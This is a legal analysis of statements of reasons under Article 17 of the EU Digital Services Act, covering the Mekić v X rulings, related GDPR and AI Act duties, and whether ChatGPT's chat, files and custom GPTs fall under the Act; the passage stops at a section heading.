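# Statements of reasons under Article 17 of the EU Digital Services Act as a template for disclosing AI decisions to the people they affect

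## The Digital Services Act and its duty to give reasons

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's general law on the duties of online intermediaries to their users and the public. It includes rules on how companies handle reports of illegal content, how they enforce their own rules, and how users can object. Under Article 17, a company that stores material for its users must individually tell a user why it has taken down or hidden a post, stopped a payment or closed an account because the material breaks the law or the company's rules. The Act calls this explanation a statement of reasons.

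Companies submitted more than 131 million statements of reasons to the EU's public database over ten days in November 2023, according to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024). Several of the largest contributors had fully automated most or all of the decisions they reported. The duty to give reasons is therefore a working precedent for anyone drafting a duty to explain the decisions of AI systems, and its exact wording is worth studying.

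### Which services owe the duty, and since when

The Act sorts services into tiers, and each tier has the duties of the one below it plus some of its own. The lowest tier covers all intermediary services, including companies that only transmit or briefly cache data, such as internet access providers. Those companies do not have to provide statements of reasons. A hosting service stores information provided by its users at their request, as cloud storage and web hosting services do. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' information available to the public at their request, as social networks, app stores and marketplaces do. Making information public has to be more than an incidental feature of the service, so a newspaper's comment section can fall outside the category.

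The top tier consists of very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Article 17 applies to hosting services, so a search engine owes statements of reasons only if it counts as one. In *Fair Moderation Process*, the legal scholar Husovec (2024) leaves open whether search engines count, but notes that if they do, they would have to give reasons to the websites they delist.

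The Act entered into force on 16 November 2022, but most of its duties started later. Very large services had to comply four months after the European Commission, the EU's executive body, notified them of their designation. For the first of these services, that deadline fell in 2023. The Commission opened the public database in September 2023. All other services had until 17 February 2024 to comply.

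Article 17 applies to hosting services of every size, because the part of the Act that contains it has no exemption for small firms. A two-person company running a hobby forum must give its users the same statement as a global social network. Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises only from the next part, on online platforms, which contains the duties to submit statements to the database and to run a complaints system. Under a 2003 Commission recommendation, these are enterprises with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or balance sheet. A platform that qualifies as very large loses the exemption however few people it employs. In recital 57 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), the European Parliament and Council justified the exemption as a way to avoid disproportionate burdens, so they evidently did not regard explaining a decision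 to the person it affects as such a burden.

### Article 17, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 sets the trigger, the condition that makes a statement due. A hosting service must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" to any affected user when it imposes a restriction on the ground that the user's information is illegal or incompatible with the service's terms and conditions. There are four groups of restriction:

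- limits on the visibility of specific items, including removal, disabling access and demotion;
- suspension, termination or other restriction of payments;
- suspension or termination of the service, in whole or in part;
- suspension or termination of the account.

Husovec notes that the duty to give reasons to "any affected" user, read literally, might extend to people who can no longer watch a removed video, since they also use the service. He doubts that the legislators intended this, and the statement ordinarily goes to the person who supplied the content.

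Under paragraph 2, the duty applies at the latest from the date of the restriction, whatever the reason for it and however the service carried it out. Article 17 does not give the user a hearing beforehand. Paragraph 2 also exempts the service from the duty if it has no electronic contact details for the user or if the material is deceptive high-volume commercial content (spam).

Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents:

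- (a) what the service did and, where relevant, for which territory and how long;
- (b) the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on someone's notice or on its own investigation, and, where strictly necessary, who sent the notice;
- (c) where applicable, what use it made of automated means in taking the decision, including whether automated means found the content;
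- (d) for allegedly illegal content, the legal ground, with an explanation of why the content is illegal on that ground;
- (e) for an alleged breach of the terms and conditions, the contractual ground, with an explanation of why the content is incompatible with it;
- (f) clear and user-friendly information on redress, in particular, where applicable, a complaint to the service, out-of-court dispute settlement and the courts.

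Every statement must identify the restriction, the facts and the routes of redress, and must cite either a legal or a contractual ground. It must cover duration, territory and automation only where they are relevant. The notifier's identity is the most guarded item, because legislators feared retaliation against people who report abuse, but equally feared abusive anonymous reports. Husovec explains the compromise by whether the accused person needs the notifier's identity to respond. Someone accused of trade mark infringement needs to know who claims the mark, whereas someone accused of posting sexual images of children can dispute what the picture shows without knowing who reported it.

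Items (d) and (e) require the service to name the rule and explain why the particular content falls under it. A message that cites only "our community guidelines" meets, at most, the first requirement. Item (c) covers both automated detection and automated decisions, and either can occur without the other. Detection is automated if software finds the content, whoever then decides what to do about it, while an automated decision is one where software wholly or partly determines the restriction.

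Paragraph 4 requires all this information to be clear, easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The information must also allow the user to make effective use of the redress described under (f). A statement that meets this standard is adequate, meaning that its reader can understand the decision and challenge it. Adequacy differs from fidelity, which is whether the statement gives a true account of how the service reached its decision. Paragraph 4 has no separate rule on fidelity. One can derive such a rule from paragraph 3(b), since the facts "relied on" must be those the service actually based its decision on, not a plausible set put together afterwards, but the article provides no way to check this.

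Under paragraph 5, Article 17 does not apply when a national authority orders a service to act against illegal content under Article 9, which has its own rules for informing the user.

Drafters should take the wording from the official text. A page headed *Article 17* on an unofficial website prints a different provision, with an exception for "manifestly illegal content" and a requirement to deliver the statement on a durable medium. The adopted article contains neither. Copying the exception would seriously weaken a disclosure rule, because the service would have to tell the user only its decision and its reasons whenever it judged content to be manifestly illegal. It could omit the other required contents, including the information on automation and redress.

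The purpose of the duty, set out in recital 54, is to tell users about the decision, the reasons for it and the ways to contest it, because such decisions can harm them, including their freedom of expression. The recital expressly covers decisions made exclusively by automated means. Article 17 does not prohibit services from generating the statement automatically, and Husovec expects larger platforms to be more likely to do so.

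### Four records of one decision

A single restriction can lead to several documents with different readers, and discussions of Article 17 often treat them as one. A rule for AI decisions would have to specify which of these documents it requires.

| Record | Main reader | Source of the duty | Contents | Micro and small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The service's own staff and, where they have access, auditors or regulators | None in Article 17 | Inputs, rule, system version and people involved, as recorded when the service decides | No duty under Article 17 |
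| Statement of reasons | The affected user | Article 17 | The six items in paragraph 3 | Bound |
| Database entry | The public | Article 24(5), online platforms only | The statement without personal data or redress information | Exempt, unless very large |
| Transparency report | The public | Article 15, with additions for platforms in Article 24 | Totals, complaint outcomes, error indicators | Exempt, unless very large |

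A cloud storage company of ordinary size has some of these duties but not others. If it suspends a customer's account over illegal files, it must give the customer a statement of reasons and count the case in its yearly transparency report. It does not have to send the statement to the database, because it does not make its customers' files available to the public.

The database entry resembles the statement but omits parts of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms leave out redress options because these matter only to the addressee, and the database does not hold the moderated content either. Kaushal and colleagues compared the Commission's format with Article 17(3) and found one notable departure from the legal list, the missing redress information. The Commission's explanation is reasonable, since other people have no use for the addressee's complaint link,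 but the omission means that nobody can tell from the database whether platforms gave users that link.

Article 15 requires services to publish transparency reports at least once a year, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools and the number of decisions they reversed after complaints. Neither the statement of reasons nor its database entry includes these figures, so a user who receives a statement learns that software made the decision but not how often that software is wrong. Kaushal and colleagues observe that before the database existed, outsiders had mostly aggregate figures like these, covering six months or more, and could see little of individual decisions.

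Article 17 never mentions the decision log, but a service can hardly fill in items (b) and (c) truthfully for a decision made by software unless something recorded what the software did at the time.

### Where the duty came from

The duty to give reasons first applied to public bodies. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's institutions to state the reasons on which their legal acts are based. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on automation in public bodies, calls the duty a pillar of administrative law that enables individuals to challenge decisions and courts to review them. Article 17(4) of the Digital Services Act adopts the first of these functions almost directly by tying the quality of the statement to the user's ability to seek redress.

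Older EU law on private online services focused on liability. *Platform responsibility in the European Union* describes how the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave hosting services immunity for illegal content, depending on what they knew about it. A host that received a complaint therefore had a good reason to remove the material quickly, but the directive gave it no such reason to explain the removal to the person who had posted it.

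The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the platform-to-business regulation, introduced a narrower duty to explain. Its Article 4, *Restriction, suspension and termination*, requires an intermediary such as a marketplace to give a business user a statement of reasons, on a durable medium, before or when it restricts or suspends service for that user's goods or services. The duty does not cover private individuals. The Commission has since proposed to repeal the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law, according to the European Parliament's page on *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

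The European Commission's *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act)* (2020), the proposal that became the Act, extended the idea to all users of hosting services, but only for removing content or disabling access to it. Under that draft, a platform could have demoted a post or cut off its author's advertising income without having to give a statement of reasons. Parliament and the Council both found this too narrow and added demotion and restrictions on payments, service and accounts. They also limited the duty in other ways. The draft applied whatever the reason for the removal, whereas the final article covers only restrictions based on illegality or on the terms and conditions. The draft also required every hosting service to publish its statements in the database, but the final Act requires this only of online platforms.

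The Act was new in placing this duty on private companies. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* points out that, apart from one rule on terrorist content, platforms until recently had no explicit EU obligation to build fundamental rights into their terms. Husovec describes the Act as market regulation fused with constitutional and administrative principles, a kind of due process law for companies. These principles fit platforms imperfectly because a platform, unlike a public authority, mostly bases its decisions on rules that it wrote and can rewrite. In the sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied, platforms reported 99.8% of restrictions as breaches of their own terms and only 0.2% as illegal content. A statement under Article 17 can thus show that a platform applied its rule without showing that the rule was fair. Article 14 partly addresses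 this by requiring services to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms.

### Three kinds of AI decision

Providers of AI systems are in much the same position as platforms were before 2022. They are private firms that apply mostly their own rules, at high volume and largely automatically. A comparable duty to give reasons might be desirable for three kinds of decision.

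Some decisions concern a user's content or account, as when a classifier removes an upload or an AI company suspends a subscriber for breaking its usage policy. These look most like the restrictions in Article 17(1).

Other decisions occur within a conversation with an assistant. The assistant may decline all or part of a request (a refusal), or the provider may automatically transfer the request to a different model or a more restricted mode (a model switch). Often there is no stored item to take down, and the user may not notice the decision.

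In the remaining kind, a business uses an AI system to make a decision about a person, as when an employer's software screens out a job applicant or a lender's system turns down a loan applicant. That person may have no account with the AI provider and may never have used its system, so the provider may not know whom to tell.

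## Choosing which decisions require a statement

Online services make many decisions that leave users worse off, such as raising prices, dropping features or reordering everyone's feed, without having to explain them. Article 17 requires a statement only if the service has imposed a listed restriction, the restriction concerns information that the user provided, and the service's ground is that this information is illegal or breaks its terms. These conditions suit content moderation but fit some AI decisions poorly, since a lender that rejects a loan application does not accuse the applicant of breaking any rule.

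### Measure, source and ground

The list of restrictions is exhaustive and narrower than the Act's definition of content moderation, which covers any activity that addresses illegal or rule-breaking material. In *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, Husovec (2024) sorts typical sanctions by whether they fall within the list. Redacting a post, moving it elsewhere and shadow banning (hiding a user's material without telling the user) restrict visibility. Fines and forfeited earnings restrict payments, and a cap on the complaints a user may file restricts the service. Public shaming and compulsory apologies fall outside the list.

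Article 17 requires a platform to give a user a statement only if it acted on information that user provided. A woman whose photograph appears in a stranger's deleted post did not provide the post, so she is not entitled to a statement. Conduct is a harder case, because services often suspend people for what they did over several weeks rather than for a single item. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information that breaks the law "in relation to an activity", and Husovec argues that breaches of a service's terms should be read the same way. On that reading, a suspension for harassment or fraudulent selling also requires a statement, and a service cannot avoid explaining its harshest measure by describing the offence as behaviour.

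The requirement about grounds is met if the service relies on illegality or a breach of its terms, even if it is mistaken. If only correct restrictions counted, the users with the best case for complaining would not receive a statement.

The words "regardless of why or how" in Article 17(2) are best read as covering everything about the decision except its legal or contractual ground. Otherwise, paragraph 1's requirement of such a ground would have no effect. The duty to provide a statement applies whether the service acted on a complaint or searched for the material itself, and whether a moderator or a program decided. A platform that enforces its rules against a post because an advertiser complained still owes the author a statement.

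### Where the duty falls away

The exception for official orders covers only those that meet the conditions of Article 9. Under that article, the user receives an explanation, which the authority can delay or limit. Husovec points out that authorities do not have to use Article 9. If a police force merely asks a platform to remove content and the platform agrees, Article 17 still applies. This is a useful safeguard because informal requests are harder for outsiders to trace than formal orders.

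The exception for missing contact details mostly affects people who uploaded material without registering or whose registration has lapsed. Copying it into a rule for AI assistants would be a mistake, because an assistant can display a notice in the conversation even if the provider has no contact details for the user.

The exception for spam covers only "deceptive high-volume commercial content". War propaganda from thousands of fake accounts is deceptive and high-volume but usually not commercial, so according to Husovec it would normally fall outside the exception. Recital 55 links the exception to intentional manipulation of a service, for example through bots or fake accounts, so it does not cover an honest trader who posts the same advertisement too often.

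A service may mistake an honest trader for a spammer. The trader still has a right to a statement, because the spam exception depends on what the content is, not on what the service believes it to be. But a service that believes it has caught a spammer will send nothing, so the trader may never learn that there is a decision to contest. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring services to tell anyone who asks whether they are under a restriction, and to publish how many restrictions they did not explain because they treated the content as spam.

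### Labels, rankings and demotions nobody sees

A warning label does not by itself remove or demote a post. Husovec considers it arguably not a visibility restriction unless the platform also limits access to the original, for example by blurring a violent image until the viewer clicks. Most companies seem to agree, since only Facebook had submitted entries for labels when he checked the public database. An author could therefore receive a statement about a label on one platform but not about the same label on another, even though a label reading "false information" may damage the author more than a slight demotion.

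A ranking change made for commercial reasons does not meet the ground condition, so Article 17 does not apply. For example, a marketplace that moves a seller down the page because competitors have paid for prominence has not accused the seller of anything. Among changes that do enforce the rules, Husovec uses the words "specific items of information" to separate those aimed at particular items from general adjustments to a recommender system, which can lower millions of items at once. A platform that imports a blacklist is targeting particular items and must give each affected user a statement of reasons. A platform that reduces the reach of violent content generally has to disclose this only publicly, in its transparency report and its description of how the recommender works.

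The line between general rules and individual decisions is workable but easy to exploit. A classifier that scores every post for nudity and demotes the high scorers can be described as applying a general rule or as making millions of individual decisions. AI providers could describe almost everything their systems do in either way.

Hidden demotion is legally the clearest of these cases, since recital 55 names shadow banning as a restriction of visibility, but it is hard for users to detect. A user who receives no statement may notice only that fewer people are responding, which could have many causes. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, observes that users can test for removal from search by typing in the account's name, but have almost no way to test for a lower position in recommendations. He expects users in such cases to struggle to meet the burden of proof and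 sees a role for regulators, auditors and researchers.

### Mekić v X

The case he discusses began with a testable restriction. Danny Mekić is a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers on X, formerly Twitter. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. X's detection software flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and restricted his whole account. The site stopped suggesting his account when people typed his name, left his posts out of search results and hid them from the timelines of people who did not follow him.

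Mekić learned of this from other users. X reviewed the post, found no breach and lifted the restriction on 16 October, without telling him of either step. He wrote to the company several times and received, among other things, an automatic reply that pointed him to the Help Centre. In January 2024, after he had gone to court, X's lawyers confirmed what had happened.

Mekić brought two cases. In the small-claims case, X argued that Article 17(1)(a) concerns specific items of information, whereas X had restricted an account. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected this argument on 5 July 2024, because reducing the visibility of a whole account also reduces the visibility of each post in it. X also cited the size of its platform as a defence. The judge found that X had not substantiated this defence and that the Act requires more of large platforms. The judge also found that X's messages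 to Mekić did not amount to a statement of reasons. The automatic reply contained none of the required information. X could not prove that Mekić had received a later email, which was too general in any case. The letter from X's lawyers omitted the extent of the restriction and the routes of redress.

The Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached Article 17 but gave Mekić almost no remedy for it. It refused to declare X's conduct unlawful because he now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the breach. It also refused to order a proper statement of reasons, because the proceedings had produced the information and Mekić had little need to be told of his right to sue when he was already in court. The $1.87 he won was a refund of his subscription fee for breach of contract, although Leerssen calls the judgment the first award of damages under the Act. On this approach, a service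 loses little by giving reasons only to users who sue. X told the court that the procedure allowed no appeal.

In the contract ruling, the judge held that X's terms allowing it to withdraw paid features "at any time and for any reason", which X had relied on, were unfair to consumers. If those terms had stood, a service could have tried to restrict users under its general discretion, without alleging a breach, and then argued that the ground condition was not met and no statement was required.

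The other case rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the parameters of its detection system. On 4 July 2024, a different judge of the Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected that argument. The judge held that a person had to take part in the decision to restrict the particular account, and that this counted as human involvement only if the person had authority to change the result and examined all the relevant data.

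The judge also found the effect significant. Mekić used the account to build his professional profile, and being associated with child abuse could have had serious consequences for him. There was, however, no adequate evidence that X had reported him to anyone. X should therefore have told him about the restriction when it imposed it. The Amsterdam District Court gave X a month to provide the missing information, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

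X then appealed, and handed over notes from Guano, its internal record of actions on an account, with large parts blacked out as trade secrets. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and rejected most of X's objections, because X described general risks and could not say how showing these labels to this user would cause harm. The court allowed X to withhold employees' names and to replace the exact times of automated actions with the date, since exact times might show bot operators how quickly X's systems react.

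The appeal ruling came on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after the post. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data or face daily fine* (2026) reports that the €4,000 daily penalty applies if X does not comply. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen, told parliament that the ruling was enforceable immediately and applied the existing right of access without reinterpreting it.

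A Belgian case also suggests that data protection law is currently more effective than Article 17 against hidden restrictions. Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, won €27,279.03 from Meta over visibility restrictions that predated the Digital Services Act. The court held that Meta's automated decisions were unlawful under the GDPR. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it did not accept that merely mentioning "automated processing" in the privacy policy provided sufficient information.

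The blog Techdirt opposes the whole requirement because, in its view, Article 17 makes sites explain themselves to trolls and in effect outlaws shadow banning, which works only while the target is unaware of it. This is a fair description of the law, and the drawback is real, since a persistent abuser who learns of a ban can open a new account. But in Mekić's case the hidden measure restricted someone who had broken no rule, and secrecy kept him from saying so. The Court of Appeal's treatment of timestamps offers a better answer to evasion than an exemption for secret measures. Under that approach, the service tells the user about the restriction but withholds the particular details that would help an attacker.

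### What other laws use as a trigger

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since explained what the GDPR requires once a decision falls under Article 22. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held in case C-203/22, summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might.

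If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not automatically exclude the right of access whenever trade secrets are at stake. The refusal of a contract worth €10 a month was significant enough to trigger the duty to explain.

The Digital Services Act leaves data protection law intact, so one moderation decision can come under both regimes. On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its guidance on the overlap. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) states that a recommender system's presentation of particular content to users may itself be a "decision" under Article 22(1) of the GDPR,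 notably where it can have serious consequences for individuals. This remark concerns what users see, but it would be odd if showing someone a post could qualify and automatically hiding that person's entire account could not. The Amsterdam ruling had already treated such a restriction as a decision. The EDPB also expects platform regulators and data protection authorities to consult each other when they examine conduct within the other's field. Where both regimes apply, a statement that meets Article 17 may still lack the explanation of the decision's logic that the GDPR requires.

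The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places two duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. Both depend on Annex III, a list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring. Article 26(11) requires the deployer to inform people that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, provided that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right also applies when a human takes part in the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the deployer answers the person, using information that the system's developer supplies.

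Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 26 applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. The amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so on a literal reading Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A bank that receives a request under Article 86 before December 2027 may well reply that no Annex III system is legally classified as high-risk yet.

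The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is the closest equivalent to Article 17 for couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. It requires a labour platform to give written reasons when an automated system takes or supports a decision to restrict a worker's account, refuse payment or change the worker's contractual status, or a decision with similar effects. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. In a state that has not done so, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private platform.

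United States credit law is far older than the DSA. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a creditor that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or offers to supply them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation also makes a distinction similar to Husovec's between individual and general ranking changes. An unfavourable change to the terms of an existing account is not an adverse action if it affects substantially all accounts of that class.

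| Rule and starting date | What triggers it | Who tells whom | When | What | Individual decisions published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17; 2023 for the first very large platforms, 17 February 2024 for other hosting services | A listed restriction on a user's information, for illegality or breach of terms | Hosting service tells the affected user | Unprompted, by the date of the restriction | Restriction, facts, ground, any automation, redress | Yes, for most online platforms, without personal data |
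| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22; 25 May 2018 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Organisation responsible for the data tells the person | On request, normally within a month; other articles also require unprompted information | Logic involved, significance and expected consequences | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(11); 2 December 2027 | Use of an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people | Deployer tells the person | Unprompted, with no fixed deadline | The fact that it is using the system | No |
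| AI Act, Article 86; 2 August 2026 on a literal reading, but dependent on rules that start on 2 December 2027 | A decision based on the output of most Annex III systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful | Deployer tells the affected person | On request, with no fixed deadline | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Platform Work Directive; national law due by 2 December 2026 | An automated or software-supported decision on account, pay, contractual status or similar matters | Labour platform tells the worker | By the day the decision takes effect | Written reasons | No |
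| US Regulation B; 1970s | Refusal of credit or certain unfavourable changes to an account | Creditor tells the applicant or customer | Normally within 30 days of a completed application | The action, with the principal reasons or the right to request them | No |

### A list, a threshold or a test for automation

A list of measures is the easiest trigger to build into software. The service can attach a statement to each command to remove, demote or suspend, without estimating how much the user will mind. Users also have less to prove. Under Article 17, Mekić had to show only that X had reduced his visibility, whereas under the GDPR his professional use of the account became part of the argument. But legislators have to foresee the measures. The Commission's 2020 draft omitted demotion and payments, and the final list, written with platforms in mind, does not include a model switch. Adding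 the words "similar effects", as in the Platform Work Directive, would help cover unforeseen measures but make it less certain which decisions require a statement.

Requiring statements only for decisions with serious effects would cover measures that nobody thought to list and spare services from explaining trivial ones. But a service often cannot tell how serious an effect is. Losing search visibility hardly matters to someone who posts holiday pictures, but a freelancer may lose commissions. Companies would have to make this assessment millions of times a day despite having an interest in the outcome, and a user who received no statement would have no occasion to dispute it. Leerssen can imagine courts one day exempting the measures with the least impact if the duty becomes too onerous, but he regards that as a distant concern while major platforms still fail to comply with the basic duty.

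The seriousness of a decision is more useful for deciding how much procedure should follow than for deciding whether to require a statement. Husovec agrees, to a limited extent, that the Act should grade procedural rights this way, with highly structured dispute resolution for closed accounts and lighter protection for labels on sensitive content. If statements were graded the same way, every affected user would still receive one, but it would be a short automatic notice for a small demotion and a full explanation for a suspension.

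Requiring a statement only for automated decisions addresses the fear that software will repeat one mistake thousands of times. However, the company controls whether a decision is automated, and the user cannot observe it. If a moderator approves each of the software's proposals after a glance, the company can claim that a human decided, and a court then has to examine how real the review was. The Court of Justice closed a related gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such rulings help, but each came only after someone had sued. Users also need reasons when a human moderator makes the decision. Article 17 avoids the problem by requiring a statement whether or not the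 decision was automated, and by requiring that statement to disclose any use of automation.

The best starting point for AI decisions is a list of measures, with a clause covering others that have equivalent effects. Whether to keep the ground condition depends on the type of decision. It can stay for removed uploads and suspended accounts, where the provider alleges a breach. Within a conversation, it would require a notice when the provider switches models because it suspects misuse, but not when it switches because its servers are busy, even though the user may notice the same drop in quality. For loans and jobs, the condition has to be dropped because it would exclude nearly every rejected applicant. Regulation B and the GDPR already base the duty to explain on what happened to the person, whether or not anyone accused them of breaking a rule.

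## Whether the duty already reaches chatbots and AI agents

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act's categories describe services that store or pass on other people's information. A chatbot writes its own text, but it may also store conversations and uploaded files and offer assistants that other users have built. The provider's duty to give reasons for a decision therefore depends on which part of the service the decision affects. The European Commission has so far classified ChatGPT only as a search engine.

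### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", which makes it a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. A Commission source in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* had given a simpler reason, that ChatGPT can redirect users to a website if they ask. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok.

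OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the company's method of counting (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. Both figures leave out people who use ChatGPT only to chat. Lorente and Gardhouse (*Between search and platform*, 2026) argue for counting every ChatGPT user, partly because the system itself determines when to search.

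The additional duties start by January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to society, for example to elections, minors and mental health. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) lists other duties of this tier, including a yearly independent audit, a public archive of advertisements, data access for researchers and a transparency report every six months. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. None of these duties requires OpenAI to explain an individual decision to the user it affects.

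It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission does not appear to have separated the product's functions. They contrast this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. OpenAI's statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* refers only to "ChatGPT search". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. Even then, the risk assessment might cover refusals, but the users whose requests were refused would not receive reasons.

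The designation therefore does not by itself trigger or rule out Article 17, which binds hosting services, or Article 24(5), which binds online platforms. Under recital 15, the Act applies separately to each service that a provider offers. The Commission followed this approach in January 2026, when it designated WhatsApp for its public Channels but not for private messaging. ChatGPT could likewise be a search engine when it searches the web, a hosting service for the files it keeps and an online platform for its public catalogue of assistants. A Commission spokesman said that language models in general could fall under the Act, but only "on a case-by-case basis" (Williams and Meijer, 2026, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*).

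### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models do not fit the definition of hosting, which covers information that users provide and ask the service to store. Users of these models request information, and the model produces the text. They also cited the Court of Justice's judgment in C-324/09, under which a service can lose its hosting status by giving up its neutrality, such as by promoting users' content. A chatbot interferes even more than that because it writes the content itself.

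Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's output but not for prompts or for the instructions users write to build their own assistants. They also cite the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila, who argued in 2023 that search engines could count as hosting services and that ChatGPT similarly keeps queries and user information on its servers.

The neutrality argument is weaker under the Digital Services Act than it may appear. Recital 18 removes a provider's exemption from liability for users' illegal content if the provider plays an active role that gives it knowledge or control of that content, but it does not release the provider from its duties to users. On this reading, a company could be fully liable for what its model writes and still have to explain why it deleted a customer's file.

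Under the same recital, the liability exemption covers information from users, not from the provider itself, so it should not protect ChatGPT's own answers even if ChatGPT were called a platform. This weakens the warning by Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, that the platform label would have shielded OpenAI from liability.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and treat every search engine as a hosting service because it stores queries to personalise results. If a court agreed, the designation would make Article 17 apply after all. However, their argument concerns information that searchers provide, so it would do little to help a website that disappears from the results.

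#### Stored chats

Lorente and Gardhouse infer a request for storage from the fact that users type their prompts and can reopen the conversation weeks later. They note that recital 14 requires a "direct request" before information counts as disseminated to the public, while the definition of hosting requires only a request. Their inference is strong for an ordinary chat history but weak for a temporary chat, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days even though the user chose a mode meant not to save it. It is also weak for storage used to train future models, which serves the provider more than the user. Even in a saved chat, the model's replies are hard to describe as information that the user provided.

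#### Uploaded files

Uploaded files are an easier case because the user supplies the whole item. A document kept in an account for later use is hard to distinguish from one in cloud storage, which the Act plainly treats as hosting. A file the service reads once and discards is more like a prompt in a temporary chat.

#### Shared conversations

ChatGPT users can create a link that opens a conversation to anyone who has it. A user who does this arguably provides the whole conversation, including the model's replies, just as someone who posts an AI-generated picture on a social network provides the picture. The service hosts the conversation but probably does not act as an online platform. Recital 14 requires that the information be easily accessible to users in general without further action by the person who provided it, and that person still has to share the link. Lorente and Gardhouse reach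 the same conclusion because ChatGPT has no searchable directory of shared chats. They add that Meta's chatbot arguably already acts as an online platform because it has shown users' conversations publicly.

#### User-built assistants

The strongest case is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with particular instructions and files. The creator clearly wants OpenAI to store it, and can publish it in the GPT Store, where any registered user can find it. That makes the store an online platform unless it falls under the exception in recital 13 for minor features that cannot technically be used without the main service. A custom GPT needs ChatGPT to run, but a store with its own search, featured selections and leaderboard is hard to describe as minor.

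AI companies' own filings mostly suggest that the Act covers their services in part. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It tells users that they can challenge certain decisions under Article 20, which binds only online platforms. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Act covers "some aspects" of its chatbot service, Claude.ai. Inflection AI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* invites users of its chatbot Pi to report illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. These filings are evidence of how the companies read the law, although a company may follow a rule as a precaution without conceding that it applies.

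### Six events under present law

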